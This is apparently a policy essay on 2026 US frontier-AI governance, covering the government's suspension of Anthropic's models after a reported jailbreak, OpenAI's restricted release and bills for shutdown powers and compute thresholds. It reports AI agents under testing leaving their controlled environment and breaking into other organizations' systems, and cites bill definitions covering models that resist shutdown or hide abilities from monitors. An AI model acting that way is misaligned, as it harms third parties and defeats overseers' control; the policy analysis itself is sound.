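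The signed version of the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, was mostly about hacking. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer could also work with officials to choose those partners.

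The order uses a classified standard instead of a compute threshold. A developer can calculate whether a training run will exceed 10^26 operations, but it can't be sure whether a model meets the classified standard without asking the government.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That assurance applied only to section 3. Section 5 left every agency's existing legal authority intact, so a department could still require a license if another law allowed it.

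Lawyers soon suggested that the voluntary framework might lead to stricter regulation. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called it "a voluntary framework with mandatory implications" and cited the "significant institutional architecture" behind it, including the NSA's tests and a government-managed review period. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) said it could become a foundation for "more substantial federal oversight" and advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. These were cautious forecasts for clients. The mechanism is the same as in Volokh's camera example, with the NSA's tests in place of the cameras.

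### From release to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. If so, officials already had the kind of early access that the June order envisaged, though the framework did not exist yet.

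The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, summarizes Sacks's account of the government's side, in which the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model and Anthropic refused. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, likewise cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic mentions no such request in either of its statements.

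The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models and made no exception for Anthropic's employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone within hours. Its older models stayed available.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the administration knew this would happen and was using export controls to stop the release altogether. It cited an official who told Axios that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defenses. This supports Transformer's reading, because an administration worried only about foreign access would have had less reason to seek a general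 pause.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied on 12 June that the technique had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. On 30 June it acknowledged that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but said every other model in its own tests, including much weaker ones, could do the same. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specifics about the government's concern, so outsiders had little evidence for checking either side's account.

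Anthropic also made a slippery-slope argument. It said that if the government required every developer to withdraw any model with a narrow jailbreak, this would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The argument is reasonable if, as Anthropic believes, no developer can prevent every jailbreak. But Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable abilities, so it was not applying that rule to every developer.

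On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly lifted the block on Mythos. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes Lutnick's finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners. Entities on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees could now use Mythos without a license. According to Bove, the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable stayed offline, and Fortune (2026) reported the next day that it was unclear what Anthropic had needed to do to satisfy the government.

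Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic made four further commitments:

- to give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign staff to help officials test them;
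- to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- to provide dedicated teams and computing power for joint research;
- to work toward a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

It isn't public which of these commitments Commerce required, if any. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic said the commitments partly continued nearly two years of cooperation. But the company had just lost its main product for more than two weeks, so it had little bargaining power.

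### The "is informed" letter

Lutnick's June letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, was what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that such a letter lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a particular company, in confidence, that it now needs a license to export something. The bureau doesn't have to consult the public first, as it would for a new rule. Rozenshtein notes that the bureau had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but that nobody had enforced export controls against access to an AI model before.

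The letter cited two provisions. The first, a regulation on military intelligence, covers particular uses by users from a defined set of countries, including China and Russia. It is a poor basis for the directive, which covered foreigners from every country, and the letter didn't identify any military-intelligence use. The second, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It is a better basis, but it still applies only if using Fable counts as an export.

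It is hard to treat use of the model by someone in Paris as an export, because the model stays in an American data center, which receives the user's question over the internet and sends back an answer. For a foreigner in Chicago, the government needed the idea of a "deemed export". Under the export regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. An engineer in California who gives a controlled design to a Canadian colleague, for example, is treated as having exported it to Canada.

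The Harvard essay questions whether letting someone use Fable is a "release" in this sense, since users never see the weights, architecture or source code. The bureau said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could answer that foreign laboratories have copied models' abilities through distillation, which means asking a model huge numbers of questions and training another on the replies. The essay responds that people can also work out source code, with difficulty, from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs.

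Rozenshtein, who considered the government's legal authority "plausible", also raised the theory that some of Fable's answers might qualify as technology under the regulations if they helped someone build tools for a cyberattack. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. This theory avoids the problem of release, because every answer reaches the user. But the letter named the two models, not any kind of answer, and most answers have nothing to do with hacking. To defend a blanket ban on these grounds, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

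In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. Rozenshtein thinks the House saw a need for the bill because the controls had not traditionally covered such use. The government's other legal powers were of little use. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule included a category that would have covered closed models' weights, but the Trump administration had announced it would rescind the rule. The main sanctions statute covers some cloud services but bars controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

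The government's strongest argument was for controlling Fable's weights. That would have affected some of Anthropic's foreign engineers, but no ordinary customer would have lost access to the model.

### Legion's lawsuit

A customer, Legion, sued the US government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion is an American company that makes software for litigators, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", because competitors would gain ground every day it went without the model. Legion argued, among other things, that using a model over the internet is not a release of technology and that the models' answers might be protected informational materials.

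Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, said he sued because he thought the order set a dangerous precedent. He asked what would stop the government from doing the same to another developer, such as OpenAI.

*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims after the government withdrew the directive. Commerce had used a doubtful power for 18 days, and because no court ruled on it, the same power remains available for the next dispute.

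### OpenAI's limited release

Within three days of Rothrock's remark, the government had asked OpenAI to hold back a new model. Raj (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6*, relays an Axios report that the request came from the two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy, and calls it the first attempt to limit a frontier model before its public release. OpenAI complied, and on 26 June it gave a small group of partners access to GPT-5.6. It said it hoped to release the model generally in the coming weeks.

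Accounts differ on how much say the government had over that group. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that it included about 20 companies and that the government had approved their participation. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says only that the company told the government about the partners' participation. Altman's comment suggests that officials were more than just informed. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*, he wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he didn't like "the government picking the customers".

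OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default and presented the limits as a short-term step while it helped the administration develop the framework from the 2 June order. Axios similarly described an interim period in which the government had announced a plan to evaluate new models but had not yet explained how it would work. Washenko (2026) summed up the development as "So much for voluntary review" in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*.

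### Had licensing arrived?

Days after the Fable shutdown, Transformer concluded that releasing a frontier model now required the government's permission. It noted that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, had long wanted the government to have this power, but called this "the worst version" of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after the release.

Transformer was plainly right in one sense, because the letter required Anthropic to get a license before letting a foreigner use either model. But neither the letter nor the request to OpenAI worked much like an ordinary licensing system.

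| | Ordinary licensing system | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Everyone who meets a general definition | Two named models from one company | One company's new family of models |
| Timing | Before release | Three days after release | Before release |
| Duration | Until the law changes | 18 days, less for some Mythos users | Weeks, as OpenAI planned it |
| Criteria | Published in advance | None published | None published |
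| Review | A set procedure for challenging a refusal | Private talks, and a customer's lawsuit that ended without a ruling | No formal decision to challenge |

The Fable directive was closer to a power to halt a release than to licensing. Anthropic put the model on sale without anyone's approval, and it would have stayed on sale if Commerce had done nothing. The request to OpenAI was more like licensing because it came before the release and the company waited, but it had no legal force.

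The letter also received less scrutiny than an ordinary export license. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed it and didn't need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review license applications (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler denied that a phone call from Amazon had prompted the action and said the government had evaluated the risks itself. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policy now came in private letters to individual companies instead of rules that applied equally to all.

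Kessler gave the strongest evidence for de facto licensing when Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the June order. A developer may decline to join a voluntary framework, but it has to take that answer into account. According to the government, Anthropic had refused a request and then received an order. OpenAI had seen this happen when it received its own request two weeks later.

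Two cases are limited evidence. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over its contract, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the directive, so some officials may have been retaliating. Kessler's threat depends on a legal theory that might fail in court. But a company deciding whether to launch can't wait for a court to rule, and Legion's experience suggests that the government can end a case by backing down.

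By July 2026, the largest American developers therefore faced what could fairly be called de facto licensing, at least for models with strong hacking abilities. Developers of weaker models did not, and nothing in either case required a company to get approval before training.

### Export law or safety law?

The outcome partly matches what opponents of safety laws had predicted. Huddleston feared that innovators would need the government's permission. That fear was misplaced for Biden's reporting duty, but it fits OpenAI's position in June 2026 fairly well. However, Commerce relied on export law rather than a safety law. Biden's order was no longer in force, and SB 53 contained no power to halt models.

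One reading is that critics correctly predicted a slippery slope but misjudged where it would begin. The government restricted exports of advanced chips in 2022, wrote a rule for model weights in January 2025, and restricted access to a running model in June 2026. The same bureau took all three steps, and the last two relied on the same statute. A commenter on Transformer's article described much the same progression, from chips to compute to "access to cognition itself". This looks like a real slippery slope because officials reused an existing power, agency and procedure for a purpose the original rules had not clearly covered. But the sequence began with export controls meant to keep chips from foreign rivals, and critics who spent 2024 fighting SB 1047 were opposing the wrong measure.

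The other reading is that this was not a slippery slope from safety law. A model with unusual hacking abilities came out, a trusted company reported a flaw, and the developer refused to withdraw the model. An administration in that position would look for any statute it could use, and this one would have found the export regulations even if Biden had never asked for test results. The main link to 2023 is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested Fable's safeguards and began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic says the center's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong, so the center's work, as far as anyone has described it, helped Fable return.

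The second reading is better supported as an account of what safety laws caused, which was very little. The first is a better warning about export controls, and it suggests that repealing or blocking safety laws does little to limit a government that wants to stop a model. Rozenshtein and Anthropic both concluded that Congress should write a proper process for blocking dangerous models, with standards that officials have to meet. Most critics of safety laws would dislike that conclusion. A statute like this could have forced Commerce to explain its decision in June. It would also have given the government a stronger legal basis, which might have made the resulting order harder for a developer in Anthropic's position to challenge.

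The lawyers who warned about the June order made somewhat more accurate predictions than the critics of 2023. Within weeks, voluntary review came under pressure to become compulsory. The Fable letter got its legal force from other law and could have gone out without the order. But the order gave officials a procedure they could press companies to follow, and OpenAI cited the order as part of its explanation for its limited release. Kessler told the committee he expected the government to develop more rules for frontier releases, though he also said he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

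## After the agent break-ins: bills for shutdown powers and bans

In 2026, AI agents being tested at leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, broke into other organizations' computer systems. Members of Congress could now cite a concrete danger, and support grew for powers that had seemed unlikely a year earlier. None of the federal bills described here had become law by early December.

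### The FRONTIER Act's audits and emergency orders

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that combines reporting duties, audits and a power to halt models, sorts developers into three tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows it. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would have to give a licensed auditor continuing access.

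The licensed auditor would judge whether the developer had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the model to the commerce secretary, but could not block the model. Auditors would lose their licenses if models they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had flagged the problem and the developer had ignored it. This would give them a reason to be strict, which Bullock found lacking in Illinois's audit law.

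The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure has three steps:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts 45 days at most. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
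3. The secretary may then issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days, but the secretary can renew it repeatedly by making a new finding each time.

Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring ten years in prison.

The bill defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, with the same thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. Its trigger is an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The word "present" describes the risk, so on a literal reading the harm itself could be years away. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds, so a shutdown as long as the 18-day Fable directive could begin and end without review.

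Even so, the bill would give developers more protection than Anthropic had in June. It would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop an official who used another route. But an official might avoid this requirement by giving a different reason for the restriction, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals.

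In September, the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte said he hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined AI package could reach the floor in December (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lau and colleagues report that by 1 December he had not agreed to Trahan's rewrite, which would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement.

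### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want the power to halt AI models that have already misbehaved. Their U.S. House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems built with more than $100 million of computing power. These companies would have to be able to cut off users and shut the systems down, and would have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

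The homeland security secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include unintended behavior that kills ten people or does $100 million in damage. They also include a system interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction or hiding its abilities from monitors, even if no one is hurt. An order under the FRONTIER Act can come before any incident, but the harm at risk has to be much larger.

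The Kill Switch Act has weaker safeguards. The order must be proportionate, and the secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and if the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington. But asking for reconsideration doesn't suspend the order, which has no expiry date. Disobeying the order could cost the company $20 million a day.

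The bill also repeats a drafting problem that California legislators fixed in SB 1047 in 2024. It doesn't limit the shutdown duty to copies of a model that the company controls. The bill covers only firms that offer a hosted service, so a company that only published weights would be exempt. But a firm that did both would have to shut down copies on other people's computers, which it could not do.

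It is unclear whether the bill would cover the break-ins. Its definition of an incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were being tested at the time. But a government lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just chosen to chair their caucus, wanted to pass it before the new Congress met.

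### Leaving the decision to a court

Two bills would create grounds for lawsuits against the developers and operators of AI agents that hack, according to Crowell & Moring. They are the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act. After a hack, a court would decide the claim, and the company would have the ordinary protections of a defendant. Neither bill would let an official stop a release. Neither had passed, but either would create the kind of liability that California, New York and Illinois left out of their frontier laws.

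Anthropic drafted a bill that would let the government halt a model only through a court. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model. The government would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control, with harm above the FRONTIER Act's thresholds. Developers would also have to test models, report incidents and undergo regular outside reviews.

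Of the proposals for halting models, this one protects developers best, because a judge would have to agree before a model went offline. Anthropic has an interest in that protection, having lost its newest models because of a Commerce Department letter. Baker Botts notes that none of the recently disclosed incidents did damage on the scale the draft specifies, although the government would need to show only a risk of such damage. In early November the proposal was a private draft that Anthropic had shared with members of Congress, and it had not been introduced as a bill.

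### The ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* is the strongest measure proposed. It would ban developing or deploying any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or one capable of disempowering humanity. Offenders could face 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty", presumably dissolution.

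The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. The pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026). If developers then had to pass a review before proceeding, the pause would become a licensing system. The sponsors' summary includes an expert advisory board but mentions no hearing or appeal.

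The definition could cover products already on sale. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI's president said the company's new model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Crowell & Moring list more specific criteria in the introduced bill, including the ability to enter secured systems without authorization and to keep running when a person tries to shut the model down. Existing agents have already entered secured systems, so the definition's reach depends largely on whether a model must meet every criterion or only some.

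The Senate and House versions were both in committee in November. Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, was planning another bill to ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal guardrails were in place. That bill would also punish employees who deployed unauthorized systems, which implies that systems would need authorization.

### The administration's accord

The Trump administration began with a voluntary commitment. On 29 September, Trump and executives from six AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists what the companies promised:

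- internal controls on models during training and use;
- an internal team to check that the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the other checks.

Trump called this "self-policing". According to the accord, it might make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time", but until then a company that broke them would face no legal penalty under the accord.

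On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days, by the start of February 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it, and its other leaders include Emil Michael, who had written the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic.

Clayton soon suggested going further than the accord. On 17 October, he said Americans wanted to know that "the government is the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, 2026). He told companies whose products hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." MeriTalk also reports that the force was considering mandatory incident reports. Trump had revoked Biden's reporting duty, so a new one would be a notable reversal, but the administration had not imposed one by early December.

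### What the election changed

The November elections improved the bills' chances, but not enough for Democrats to pass them alone. Lau and colleagues put the new Democratic majorities at 259–173 or better in the House and 56–44 in the Senate. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, and Democrats are about 31 votes short of that in the House and 11 short in the Senate.

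In September, Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN, so he could well veto the stronger bills. The FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act have Republican sponsors, so their prospects are better than the ban's. Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire.

### Slope or shock?

A critic of the first reporting laws could see these bills as the later stages of the slide they had feared, while a defender could say that Congress was responding to agents that had broken into other people's computers. Based on the bills' definitions and dates, which explanation fits better depends on the power in question.

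| Proposal | What it shares with earlier measures | When it took shape |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: reports and audits | The 10^26 threshold; SB 53's figures for deaths and damage; outside audits, as in Illinois | A draft on 4 June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act: emergency orders | A power to halt models, which SB 53 lacks | Between that draft and the July bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act | SB 1047's shutdown duty and $100 million compute figure; SB 53's $500 million revenue figure and 15-day reports | Text dated 13 July 2026 |
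| Sanders–Casar ban | The EU's 10^25 threshold, for the pause | September 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | SB 53's figures for deaths, damage and revenue | A framework in June 2026, then a bill |

The slippery-slope argument is strongest for reporting and audits. Broadband Breakfast described safety plans and licensed auditors in the June draft, which predated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites lawyers who thought the act's provisions drew on the frontier laws developed in California, New York and Illinois. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes OpenAI's June blueprint as a proposal to write recent and pending state laws into federal law. State disclosure rules therefore made federal ones easier to draft, though with the support of a company the rules would bind.

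The emergency power looks more like a response to the Fable directive than to the attack. The secretary could restrict a model's use by "particular persons or categories of persons", as Commerce had done with foreigners, and the clause binding the president would prevent some improvised shutdowns. The bill's text is dated 22 July, only days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the attack, which left little time to write some 16 pages of procedure.

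Lieu's bill also predates OpenAI's disclosure, even though Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) presents it as a response. The break-ins seem to have helped him promote a bill he had already written. In August he said the break-ins made it urgent to pass the bill that year, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The bill's closest predecessor is SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. A vetoed bill can keep people discussing an idea, but it can't set up an agency or a reporting system that makes the next law easier to carry out.

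Some proposals for strong powers are older than the reporting laws that supposedly led to them. On 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill with fines of at least $1 million a day (Legisletter, *S. 2938*, 2025). The bill would require developers above a compute threshold to take part in a federal evaluation program before deploying a model, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The two senators had already proposed licensing in 2023, so SB 53 can't have given them the idea.

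Events explain the other proposals better than a slippery slope does. The liability bills deal directly with hacking by agents, and Sanders argued for his ban by saying that AI executives had admitted they were losing control. The administration's interest in mandatory incident reports is especially hard to attribute to a slippery slope, because the administration had opposed state AI laws and revoked the federal reporting duty. The alarming news did not come from those state laws either, since California itself says SB 53 did not require a report of the Hugging Face attack.

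Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, is the clearest personal link between the early state laws and future federal ones. San Francisco voters elected him to the House in November. Crowell & Moring report that he wants federal transparency rules, independently verified safety standards, and fines for companies that violate them. He was not in Congress in 2026, so he could not sponsor any of that year's bills. If he and his allies pass a law in 2027 that lets officials halt models, and officials use SB 53's reports and definitions to do so, critics will have much better evidence of a slippery slope than the 2026 bills provide.

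## Did compute thresholds and oversight bodies outgrow their first purpose?

The federal bills of 2026 all need a vote in Congress, but critics of frontier AI laws also feared that regulation could expand without one. In their account, a legislature sets a high compute threshold and lets an agency change it, and the agency lowers it until ordinary developers have to comply. The agency may also expand its own role.

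The fear that officials would keep lowering compute thresholds rests on a sensible view of their incentives. Officials will be blamed if a model they left uncovered does harm, but few people will notice if a small company has to file reports on a harmless one. Officials also have a respectable reason to lower thresholds, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. At those rates, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations would require only 10^25 within about seventeen months to four years. Anyone who wanted the law to keep covering the same capabilities would then have grounds to lower the threshold tenfold.

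### Who may change a threshold

The main laws and proposals all allow changes in either direction. They differ in who decides and who can object.

| Measure | Who may change the compute threshold | Check | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | The commerce secretary | Consultation with three other departments and the director of national intelligence | Model thresholds unchanged when the order ended |
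| SB 1047 | A state agency, every year from 2027 | Approval by a nine-member board | Vetoed |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, by delegated act | The Parliament or the member states can block it | No known change |
| SB 53 | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from a state department | An ordinary vote | First recommendations due by January 2027 |
| RAISE Act | Apparently only the legislature, though a new office can write rules for applying the act | An ordinary vote | Not yet in effect |
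| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The energy secretary, by proposal | A joint resolution of Congress | Not enacted |

The 2023 order had the weakest check on changes, because it required the commerce secretary to consult colleagues but gave none of them a veto.

SB 1047's board could have vetoed an attempt by the agency to expand the bill's coverage, but it might also have approved one. The governor would have appointed five of its nine members, subject to state Senate confirmation, and legislative leaders would have appointed the other four. The bill reserved one seat for the AI industry and one for the open-source community, so developers would have been represented but would not have had a majority. Other seats were for experts in AI safety, weapons of mass destruction and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, who might have been more willing to approve a lower threshold.

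A delegated act lets the Commission change technical parts of an EU law without a full legislative process. Article 51, as published on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the thresholds through such acts when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Parliament and the member states normally have three months to object.

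The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has the strictest check, because a new definition would take effect only after both chambers approved it. But the bill's instructions to the Energy Department are a stronger reason to worry about expansion than its 10^26 threshold. Biometric Update reports that the department would have to propose a permanent oversight system, including licensing requirements, within 360 days and develop options for "potential nationalization" if superintelligence seemed likely. The testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

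### What officials have changed

No official is known to have lowered a compute threshold for models under any of these measures. The one American proposal to revise the 2023 order's technical conditions would have relaxed the definition of a large computing cluster, and it never became final.

In Europe, the Commission narrowed the rules before they took effect. Its April 2025 working paper suggested treating a generative model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^22 operations. The final guidelines that July raised the figure to 10^23, which exempted smaller models. Officials had considerable freedom to make this change because the Commission set the figure through guidelines, without needing a delegated act. The lower tier was still broad. The Stack reported that Epoch AI, an AI research institute, had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 and another 126 that might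 qualify.

Most political pressure on the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk has also been to raise it. In January 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) reported that France wanted the threshold updated before the duties began to apply that August. France and Germany wanted to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, who had called SB 1047 a bare minimum, also supported revising the threshold, so support wasn't limited to governments with an industry to protect.

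The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, although tens of models were likely to cross it in the coming months. Nothing public since then indicates a change.

The Commission has less need to lower the threshold than critics assumed, because it can designate an individual model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk. Designation would expand the law's reach more directly than lowering the threshold by delegated act, and neither the Parliament nor the member states can veto it. There is no public record of the Commission having used this power.

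### How coverage grows when nobody changes the number

A fixed compute threshold covers more models as developers train larger ones. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, it increases tenfold in about eighteen months.

The rate fits two well-known models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, and that xAI's Grok-3, released 23 months later, took 4.6 × 10^26. Compute rose 22-fold between them, compared with about 19-fold at a growth rate of 4.6-fold a year. If the trend continued for two more years, the largest model of early 2027 would take nearly 10^28 operations. A developer using about a hundredth of that compute would still reach the American threshold, and one using about a thousandth would reach the European one.

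The number of models above a threshold depends on both the size of the largest run and how many developers train near the frontier. The first row of this table is Epoch AI's count. The other figures for 10^26 are its projections, with its low and high scenarios in brackets. The 2028 figure for 10^25 comes from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a separate 2025 forecast.

| Date | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
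|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025, counted | 33 | 2 |
| Start of 2027, projected | – | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| 2028, projected | 103 to 306 by the end of the year | About 80 |
| Start of 2030, projected | – | 235 (61 to 528) |

The two forecasts define a model differently, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. Epoch AI excludes models that are adjusted versions of earlier ones. It also found 22 more models that might have been above 10^25 in 2025. Both forecasts still imply that a threshold meant for a handful of models will cover dozens or hundreds within a few years. Epoch AI concludes that regulators would need either more capacity or thresholds that change over time.

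Andreessen Horowitz correctly predicted that the number of models above 3 × 10^25 operations would at least triple within a year. The firm counted three in August 2024, and Epoch AI's list has ten released models estimated to exceed that level by mid-2025. But only two models on the list had passed 10^26, the compute threshold that SB 1047 would have applied to them.

More models do not necessarily mean more companies. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from only twelve developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made nineteen of them. Mistral's presence on the list helps explain why France wanted a higher threshold, since a European company had the same systemic-risk duties as much richer American rivals. But Mistral was training models at a scale no university or small software company could afford.

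Cheaper compute, the reason critics gave most often, accounts for only a small part of the growth in training compute. In Epoch AI's projection, spending on the largest training run roughly triples each year, while the computing power that a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold. With prices falling at that rate, a run of 10^26 operations that costs $100 million would still cost about $27 million after five years and would take more than seventeen years to reach $1 million. A fixed threshold would therefore cover many more products from large companies long before it affected hobbyists.

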